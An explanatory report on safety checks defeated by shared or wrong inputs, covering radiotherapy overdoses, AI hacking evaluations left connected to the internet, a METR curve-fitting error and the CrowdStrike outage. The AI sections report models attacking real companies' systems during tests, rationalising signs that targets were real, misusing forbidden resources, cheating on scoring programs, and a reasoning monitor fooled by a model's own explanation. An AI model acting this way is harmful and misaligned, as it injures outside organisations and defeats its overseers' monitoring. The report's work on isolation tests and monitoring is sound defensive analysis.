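The Edinburgh staff trusted their own arithmetic more than RadCalc, which was right. Radiographers believed that the program did not work well for this arrangement of beams, and one told the inquiry that "you have to make the RadCalc fit the calculation". A fourth radiographer tried to resolve the difference and then a physicist took over, but nobody rechecked the manual calculation. Ortiz and colleagues had warned of the opposite problem, that too much confidence in computers can make staff less alert.

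Someone changed the dose from each beam in RadCalc from 200 to 400 cGy. The inquiry could not establish who did it or why. One possible reason was an instruction to enter "the prescribed dose per fraction", which a user could take to mean the total from both beams. The centre had revised its instructions for the program earlier that year without retraining staff.

The saved RadCalc result was 488 monitor units per beam. Monitor units are proportional to dose, so the program would have given about 244 before the change.

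| Comparison | Manual calculation | RadCalc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the manual calculation had been right | 246 | 244 | 0.8% |
| Wrong manual calculation, original inputs | 493 | 244 | 102% |
| Wrong manual calculation, doubled inputs | 493 | 488 | 1.0% |

The final comparison was well within tolerance, but it no longer tested whether the dose was right. When investigators recreated the change, RadCalc displayed a warning that the beams would together exceed the prescribed dose by 100 per cent. The physicist said this warning "didn't ring alarm bells" because such warnings sometimes appeared when a plan had several reference points.

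The radiographers who operated the accelerator could also have noticed the high setting. They told the inquiry that they had probably been concentrating on positioning the patient, which was difficult because of the patient's condition. Staff found the error while completing the records, 11 days after the last treatment.

### Inputs that both calculations share

RadCalc calculated the monitor units afresh, but it did not collect all its inputs afresh. The Edinburgh inquiry describes where they came from.

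| Input to RadCalc in Edinburgh | Where it came from | What the comparison could test |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed dose and number of fractions | Imported from the patient records system, where a radiographer had typed them | The manual calculation, but not a wrong prescription |
| Arrangement of the beams | Imported from the same system | Whether the manual calculation had allowed for both beams |
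| Depth of the treatment point and distance to the skin | Entered by hand in RadCalc | A slip in either set of entries, unless both came from the same wrong figure |
| Monitor units from the manual calculation | Imported for comparison | The result under test |

A second calculation can import the prescription and still be useful, since both calculations are meant to produce the same dose and importing avoids new typing errors. But someone still has to compare the imported dose with the doctor's original prescription, because the program will accept a wrong one. RadCalc's maker told the inquiry that Edinburgh could also have imported the treatment point from the planning system, which would have removed several manual steps. However, the check would have been less independent, because a wrong point in the planning system would then have affected both calculations.

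Beam measurements can be another shared source of error. In 1988, a British hospital changed the radioactive source in a treatment machine and miscalibrated the new one. According to the UK government's *Safer RT unseen pathway*, nobody calibrated it independently, and 207 patients received a 25 per cent overdose over five months. Two programs that relied on the same faulty calibration would have agreed on the wrong treatment time. A physicist had to measure the beam again to find the error.

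Other mistakes occur outside the calculation. Ortiz and colleagues describe a patient whose brain scan was reversed left to right because the scanner was set to "feet first" when the patient had gone in head first. As a result, doctors treated the wrong side. A second program using the same scan could have confirmed the dose without detecting that it would go to the wrong place.

At another clinic, a physicist told an operator to set the beam opening to "40 40", meaning millimetres, and the operator set it to 40 by 40 centimetres. This mistake happened at the machine, so it could have occurred even if the dose calculation was correct. The patient later died of complications, though Ortiz and colleagues suspected that another problem had also contributed to the harm.

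Measuring the radiation that reaches the patient can catch some of these errors. Holmberg describes small detectors called diodes, which staff use to measure the dose during treatment. They have revealed systematic errors of only 1 or 2 per cent affecting large groups of patients. A diode reading at the first fraction could have exposed the Glasgow or Edinburgh overdose if staff had compared it with a dose worked out from the prescription. The patient would already have received that fraction at the wrong dose, but the Glasgow patient received 18 more and the Edinburgh patient four more.

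### How many errors the checks catch

To compare 15 common checks, Ford and colleagues examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two radiotherapy clinics reported between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been serious. For each of these, the researchers judged which checks could have detected it.

A physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have caught 63 per cent. No other single check could have caught half. Seven checks combined could have caught 97 per cent, and adding more did not raise that figure. The 2012 study also found that measuring intensity-modulated beams before treatment, a common and time-consuming check, added little.

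These percentages show what a check could catch if the person doing it noticed every detectable error. In a 2016 study, Gopan and colleagues measured how often physicists actually did so. They identified 356 potentially serious near misses that had begun before the physicist's plan review at one institution. They judged that the review had caught or could have caught 180 of them, or 51 per cent. Staff had already found some of these 180 by other means, and the remaining 125 reached the review. The physicists caught 47 of the 125, or 38 per cent.

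The gap between 63 and 38 per cent is partly because the studies used different incidents and definitions. But the 38 per cent figure is a better guide to how well checks work when busy people do them. Neither study gives the true detection rate because both omit unreported errors, as does the ATSB's study of take-off errors. Both also include errors that a second dose calculation is not designed to find, such as treating the wrong position.

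Kry and colleagues tested recalculation more directly in 2019. An American quality assurance centre mails hospitals a phantom, a plastic model of a head and neck with radiation detectors inside. Each hospital plans a treatment and delivers it to the phantom as if it were a patient, then returns the phantom, and the centre compares the measured dose with the planned one. The hospitals also submit their own measurements of the plan. The researchers recalculated the dose for 339 of these tests with a separate program and checked whether the recalculations or the hospitals' measurements had predicted the failures.

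With the usual pass marks, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to failing plans as the hospitals' measurements. Since no method can detect more than 100 per cent of failing plans, the hospitals' measurements must have detected at most about 8 per cent. Neither method detected smaller errors well.

The recalculation used the centre's reference data for each type of machine instead of the hospital's beam data, so it could reveal a fault in the hospital's model of its beam. A second program loaded with the same faulty beam data would lose this advantage. The result therefore supports recalculation with separate data, but is weaker evidence for second programs that share their data with the first.

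### Automated checks and false alarms

A computer can compare a plan with the prescription or the machine's settings without getting tired or distracted. Gopan and colleagues estimated that automated plan checks could have detected 29 per cent of the relevant errors at their institution and 64 per cent of those in an international database. The institution's figure was much lower because many of its errors concerned the position of the treatment, which is harder to check automatically than whether two numbers match.

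An automated calculation can also produce too many warnings. *Determination and use of patient curvature correction factors in electron MU calculations* (2025), a conference abstract, describes one department's audit of electron-beam treatments planned in one program and checked in RadCalc. The two results differed by 5.3 per cent on average, and 22 of 50 checks fell outside the department's 5 per cent tolerance.

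The planning program simulated the radiation's path through a scan of the patient, while RadCalc estimated the output from earlier measurements. This difference probably explains many of the failed checks, which would make them false alarms. If nearly half of all checks fail for harmless reasons, staff have reason to expect that the next failure is harmless too, as the Edinburgh radiographers did.

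The department investigated a correction for the curve of the patient's body, which could reduce the false alarms without widening the tolerance. A correction based on separate measurements could bring the two results closer while keeping the check independent. But if physicists derived the correction only by adjusting RadCalc to match the planning program, any systematic error in the planning program would carry over into the check.

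## AI cyber tests left connected to the internet

A safety-critical setting can be as simple as whether a computer is connected to the internet. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected. Irregular, an Israeli firm that assesses AI models for security risks before release, had built the test environments.

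The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, to measure their full ability. The safety of the tests therefore depended heavily on isolation.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July, after OpenAI reported that models had exploited a software flaw to escape a test and attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

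The count later rose to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a case from January. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a batch of runs that were also connected to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for direct signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious.

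| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a real company's systems, copied credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated and continued |
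| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

### How two organisations missed an open connection

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company's account explains exactly what each side had assumed, but the way they divided the work made a misunderstanding easy. Anthropic's prompt, the model's written instructions, stated there was no internet access. Irregular built the environment, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

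An Irregular engineer who saw an open connection could therefore have thought it was deliberate, and an Anthropic engineer who read the prompt would have found nothing wrong. Each company could assume that the other had verified the isolation, and could review its own part without discovering that the two parts disagreed. The Milstar launch had a similar weakness, because several groups checked parts of the software process but nobody was responsible for the whole.

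The work was also fast and hard to monitor. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete an assessment, which could involve thousands of simulations. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking test logs are full of attacks, so ordinary security software raises alarms about behaviour the testers asked for.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards, although it monitored some high-risk tests live. Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. A random 1 per cent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six harmful ones, and a 10 per cent sample would have missed all six more than half the time. The open connection could have been found before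 any model used it.

Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. This should make misunderstandings less likely, but writing "no internet access" on a form is no better evidence than writing it in a prompt. Someone still has to examine the machine, and the two companies have to agree on who will do it. If the laboratory does, its engineer should test the contractor's machine directly, because asking the contractor to confirm that the machine is isolated would be a primed check.

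### Testing the connection from inside the machine

SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Gordon Rios of the technology company Magnitude, who describes a "gap between assumed and actual configuration". An outbound connection test measures the actual configuration. It could work as follows:

1. An engineer starts a test machine with exactly the settings that the model will use.
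2. A program on that machine tries to contact several outside servers that the laboratory controls. It tries their names and their numerical addresses, and any permitted route, such as a service for downloading software.
3. The engineer checks the outside servers' logs for any contact from the machine.
4. The engineer runs the same program on a machine that is known to be connected. If the program cannot reach the servers from there, the test is broken and its earlier failure to connect proves nothing.
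5. If any message got out of the test machine, the evaluation does not start.

This test does not depend on the prompt, the contractor's description or anyone's memory of what the two companies agreed, and it would very probably have exposed the open connection in all four incidents. It would not find an unknown software flaw like the one in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because such a flaw opens a path to the internet only when a model exploits it.

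Engineers need to repeat the test whenever they change the environment. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model. Partners should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found various incorrect isolation settings that models had used, though none had led to harm outside.

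### Looking up fictional names

The target's name was a separate wrong input. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and attacked it.

Irregular says it normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website. It attributes missing the match this time to human oversight and to the domain being little known. It also warns that someone may register a matching domain after a test is designed. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who points out that these are different causes and that the company does not say which one applied. The cause matters because repeating the check before each run, as Irregular proposes, catches newly registered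 domains but may miss the same domain again if the original check was careless.

A program can do the lookup more reliably than a person using a search engine. It can check every invented company, product and website name in the test files against the internet's domain records, trying all the common endings. Those records include obscure websites that a search engine might miss. The program has to run on a connected machine outside the test, and a person has to decide what to do about each match.

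Testers could avoid the problem by registering the names themselves before anyone else does. They could also use endings such as ".example" and ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But a model might recognise such an ending as a sign of a test and behave differently. A lookup can also miss websites that isolation would block. In one run, a model went to a website whose name was only somewhat similar to the fictional one, and a search for exact matches would not have found it.

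### Comparing the prompt with the environment

The third wrong input was the statement in the prompt, which would have been true and harmless if the machine had had no internet access. Because the machine was connected, the statement gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

An automated check could compare the prompt with the environment before each run. It would need the laboratory's order, the text of the prompt and the results of tests on the machine. This example is invented and loosely based on the Opus 4.7 incident.

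| Item | Ordered | Stated in the prompt | Found by testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | None | Outside server reached | Stop |
| Target company | Fictional | Fictional | Live website with the same name | Stop |
| Target's server | Running | Running | No reply | Stop |

The second and third columns match on every line, so a check that compared only the order with the prompt would have passed the test. Generating the prompt automatically from the network settings would not be enough either. If someone had left the connection open by mistake, the prompt would correctly state that the model had internet access, and comparing the prompt with the settings would not reveal the mistake.

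The last line of the table matters because a model is more likely to look elsewhere when it cannot reach its target. Two of the models went to outside systems after failing to reach the intended target. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved before they run it.

It also asks them to list the systems and actions that are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions, so "You do not have internet access" becomes "You should not access the internet". The instruction still applies if a wrong network setting leaves the model connected, which would make the original statement false. None of the four prompts had stated which systems were off limits.

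### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's open connection also affected three other AI companies. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a model that attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. In the same week of August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during an Irregular test. Meta learned of the case from Irregular and promised a full account once it had established the facts, according to a CNBC report relayed in Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

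Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether it had other affected clients. Google turned out to be another, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported in September that it was the last of the four laboratories to disclose a breach. Constantin also reported that Irregular had informed the laboratories in late July, whereas Anthropic says it informed Irregular. Both accounts can be true if Irregular then told the other three laboratories, and CNBC reported that Anthropic was the first to raise the problem.

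Irregular describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue that came from a single test scenario. That fits the cases in which models attacked the company with the matching name, but it conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents disclosed in July used three different scenarios and had the open connection in common. Irregular's post focuses on the name and gives no total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests ran with the wrong network setting.

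Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. The company also says it is expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Woodward criticised its post for giving no dates, no names of people responsible for the changes and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them.

Cutting off the internet removes the most dangerous setting, but Irregular argues that it also makes some tests less realistic. Anthropic's rules still allow a connection in some tests if the company and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its limits.

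### Operational failure and the models' conduct

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this view, the models did what the exercise asked but had been misled about where they were. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a different account in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, saying that his company had made an error and that the models had then made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

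By September, Anthropic had said that it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. They were in effect an independent check because, unlike the original model, they had no earlier conclusion to defend.

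The internal research model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Better information about the limits of the test might therefore have restrained one model but had little effect on another.

Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four incidents with access to test records and staff. As of December 2026, METR did not appear to have published its findings, though it had published reviews of other Anthropic work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D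 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The incident report will be easier to judge if METR states what evidence it saw and what it had to leave out.

A related case has had an outside review. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the reviews that AISI and Anthropic published in October. The model tried and failed to get harmful code into a real software project. In AISI's follow-up tests, it continued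 even after researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

AISI's test is the best evidence that a model's conduct matters as well as the network configuration, because the testers intended the network setting they used. A check for unintended connections would have found nothing wrong. For the four Irregular incidents, though, the surest remedy is still operational: isolating the machines. Anthropic continues to believe that the incidents would not have happened on isolated machines, and an engineer can verify isolation in advance much more easily than a model's judgement.

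Newer models seem to behave better, but not perfectly. In November, Anthropic published a test called Siren, which gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the newest models. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to exceed them. These rates do not predict how often misuse would occur in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to invite misuse.

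Live monitoring is a further defence, and there was time for it to work because each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's explanation that the environment was simulated. This was a primed check. A monitor that checked only the machine's outgoing connections would not have received that explanation.

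## Settings that change an AI evaluation's score

An AI evaluation run without an internet connection can still give the wrong result, because the score depends on many settings besides the model, including its instructions, its time limit and the formula that turns passes and failures into one number. A wrong setting often produces a believable score. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a setting in its best-known measurement, the time horizon, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

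METR introduced the time horizon measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it prioritises evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. A wrong time horizon could mislead the people who judge those risks.

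### How METR fits the curve

Since January 2026, METR has used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated how long the rest take, including 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

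```
Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 50 per cent at a four-hour task and 20 per cent at a 16-hour task.

The fitting program searches for the values of *h* and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives similar tasks less weight so that a large family of them does not dominate the result. Each task in a family of 16 has a quarter of the weight of a task with no similar ones.

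### The penalty on steep curves

Until the correction, the program maximised a slightly different quantity:

```
10 × (how well the curve fits the results) − β²
```

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which discourages large values of a parameter. Analysts often use one to stop a curve from fitting random noise in a small dataset. This one pulled the slope, β, towards zero, which made every curve a little too flat. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's account of the correction, considered this "not well motivated", although he thought it could make sense to pull each model's slope towards the average.

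The effect of a flatter curve on the time horizon depends on where most of the results lie. In this invented example, the results fix one point on each model's curve, and the penalty reduces β from 1 to 0.9.

| Model | Point fixed by the results | Horizon if β is 1 | Horizon if β is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% success on 2-hour tasks | 8 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Middling | 50% success on 1-hour tasks | 1 hour | 1 hour |
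| Weak | 20% success on 16-minute tasks | 4 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The strong model passes most of the tasks, so the program extends its curve beyond them to find where success drops to 50 per cent. A flatter curve reaches that point further out. The weak model fails most tasks, so the program extends its curve in the other direction. The middling model has plenty of results on both sides of its horizon, which hold the 50 per cent point in place. A real fit balances hundreds of results instead of passing through one point, but METR likewise found that the penalty had raised the horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and made less difference to those in between.

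The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model in March 2026, was especially sensitive to the error because no task in the set took longer than 30 hours. Aigazine, a news site, reported METR's original estimate as about 14.5 hours. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17 per cent lower.

METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The penalty lowered this figure for most models, and affected earlier models more. In the example, the weak model's 80 per cent horizon falls from 60 seconds to 44, while the strong model's stays at 2 hours.

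### A modelling mistake that looked like a normal result

METR describes the fault as a modelling mistake, unlike the typing error in the Centaur's filter constant. The 10 was typed correctly, but METR should not have applied a meaningful penalty to the slope at all.

Still, both cases were silent errors caused by a single wrong constant. METR made the correction by raising the constant from 10 to 100,000. It left the penalty in the code, but the larger constant gives the results so much weight that the penalty has no practical effect.

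A reasonableness check would have had little chance of finding the mistake. Aigazine gave the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original estimate as 6 to 98 hours, which easily includes the corrected value. In its account, METR does not say who found the mistake or how, so the correction is not evidence that any particular check works.

### Wrong settings and defensible choices

Barry then tested other ways of analysing the same results, and several of them changed Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon more than the mistake had.

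| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original, with the penalty | About 14.5 hours |
| Corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One slope shared by all models | Just over 8 hours |
| Correction for uncertain task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

A large difference between two analyses therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. It is more useful to check whether the analysts can state a setting in advance and give a good reason for it. Leaving out published tasks is reasonable because a model may have seen them in training. Including them is also reasonable, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry attributed the drop mainly to a handful of optimisation tasks at which the model was unusually good.

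METR's penalty pulled the models' slopes towards zero, a mistake close to the sensible choice of pulling them towards their average. Giving all models the same slope is the extreme case of pulling towards the average, and in Barry's comparison it was the best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

Human task times involve similar judgements. METR combines several people's times with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. In a January article for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimated that an ordinary average would make the times about 25 per cent longer. The author thought the choices were reasonable but that consistency mattered more.

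Using the same setting for every model keeps comparisons between them valid as long as the setting affects them all in about the same way. If every task length were 25 per cent longer, every horizon would rise by 25 per cent and the growth rate would stay the same. The penalty raised the strongest models' horizons and lowered the weakest ones', so it would have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

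Even a defensible curve can lower a model's score when its results improve. Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will pass very short tasks almost every time, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve flatter, much as the penalty did. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

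### Prompts, limits and the scoring of cheating

Other settings change the results before anyone fits a curve to them. For each model, METR chooses a "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and feeds it the outcome of each step. METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks and adjusts the scaffold to prevent failures unrelated to ability. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR modified its usual scaffold slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. For open models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly.

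The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured time horizons on mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Repeating the problem in the prompt, or adding filler such as a count upwards, improved the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Gemini 3 Pro did far worse with some very long fillers. Testing with only one prompt could have overstated or understated the model's ability.

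Testers also have to decide what to do when a model cheats, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at two-hour tasks, of which it passes 10 honestly, passes 4 by cheating and fails 6. If β is 1, the time horizon depends on how testers treat the 4 passes by cheating, as follows.

| Rule for the four cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
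|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 3.3 hours |
| Count them as failures | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 hours |

The first rule is hard to defend as a measure of useful work. The last rule may understate ability, since the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Anyone comparing two models needs to know that the testers used the same rule for both.

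### Reading the transcripts

A score does not show whether a pass was legitimate, so someone has to read what the model did. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks by its staff. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. They also check whether the model's token budget, which limits how much text it can process, was large enough.

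Testers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. In an interview The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR researcher David Rein said that models could often tell they were not doing what the user wanted, but continued anyway.

Faults in a task can raise or lower a score. A broken scoring program, for example, may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring program had an error.

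Reviewers can miss cheating in runs that nobody flags. They also could not have found the penalty on steep curves by reading a transcript, because the penalty changed the analysis after the runs had finished.

### Rerunning known models on a second harness

In January 2026, METR also replaced Vivaria, the harness it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the change affected scores, METR compared five models' results on the two harnesses, using the original set of tasks.

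| Model | Horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon on Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The wide overlap between each pair's confidence intervals is weak evidence that the harnesses are equivalent, because the intervals mainly reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both harnesses ran the same tasks. METR therefore compared success rates task by task, which is a more sensitive test. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR concluded that these models were probably somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

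On the revised tasks, the differences were very small, with o3 having a horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. METR found no faulty setting through the reruns, but they helped it interpret much larger changes between the old and new versions of the evaluation. GPT-5's horizon had risen by 55 per cent, while that of one version of GPT-4 had fallen by 57 per cent. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small part to the harness.

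Both harnesses sent their results to the same fitting program, so every value in the table was calculated with the penalty. The harnesses could have agreed perfectly without revealing this error. Rerunning an old model would not have exposed it either. A reference run is good at detecting a changed setting, but it cannot detect one that has always been wrong, because the old score contains the same error.

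Reference models can also become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated earlier, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A laboratory that wants a lasting reference would do better to choose an open model and keep its own copy.

### Keeping a record that a program can check

A machine-readable record lists every setting in a fixed format so that a program can compare the settings with the published method before anyone releases a score.

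| Setting | Published method | Record of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Inspect | Inspect | Match |
| Attempts per task | 6 | 8 | Query |
| Passes by cheating | Count as failures | Count as failures | Match |
| Penalty on the slope | None | β², with a weight of 10 on the results | Stop |

The second line resembles a real difference. METR describes six runs per task on its main page on time horizons, but in its account of the correction it describes typically eight attempts, with some variation. The number may have varied between models. A record attached to each score would show which number applied.

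The check in the last line works only if someone writes the published description of the method independently of the code. If a program generated the description from the code, both columns would list the penalty and the check would pass. The check at Analex had the same weakness, because engineers compared the Centaur's constants with tables that already contained the error.

### What outsiders can recalculate

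METR publishes its analysis code and data, so others can repeat the calculation without rerunning the models. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refitted the results of 18 models with a method that assumes only that the chance of success never increases as tasks get longer. Time horizons doubled about every 130 days with this method and every 121 days with METR's type of curve, so the general trend did not depend much on the choice of curve.

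Individual values differed more. Gulyas put GPT-5's horizon at 1.8 hours, about half of METR's January estimate of 214 minutes, although their estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were within a few minutes of each other. A gap of that size cannot reveal a mistake like the penalty, because using a different curve would produce a gap anyway. An outsider looking for wrong settings should first apply METR's published formula with separate software, which should give almost exactly the same answer. Any remaining difference would point to the code or the data.

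Some reanalyses change the definition of the time horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares the model's success with that of METR's human testers and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would drop to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level on this measure would move only from early to late 2026.

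Outside calculations also need checking. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one reader used language models to refit the data with a curve that could level off at any success rate. With METR's shortest tasks included, the curve levelled off slightly above 100 per cent, which is impossible. Without them, it levelled off at about 70 per cent, even for the easiest tasks. The reader had checked only that the output was consistent and looked reasonable, and told others to discount the results if they did not trust the models to do this correctly.

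## Wrong settings in software already in use

METR could correct its time horizons by recalculating old results, but when a wrong setting goes into software that people already depend on, the harm may come before anyone can correct it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a configuration file that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through causing global tech outage*, the crashes grounded flights, took television broadcasts off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers. Microsoft estimated that they affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

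### The 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike issues new versions of the program, and between versions it sends out files of patterns for the sensor to look for. The company describes these files as configuration data, not code.

Version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024, added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch within that version. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for each pattern of this type, but the program supplied only 20 values.

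```
                     Fields 1 to 20     Field 21
Program supplies     20 values          nothing
Earlier patterns     compared           wildcard, so never read
New pattern          compared           must match, so the sensor reads it
```

The mismatch did no harm for almost five months, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the two patterns CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific 21st value. The next time Windows reported activity of this type, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

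Nobody had mistyped the new pattern. It followed the definitions file, and CrowdStrike's eventual repair was to make the program supply 21 values.

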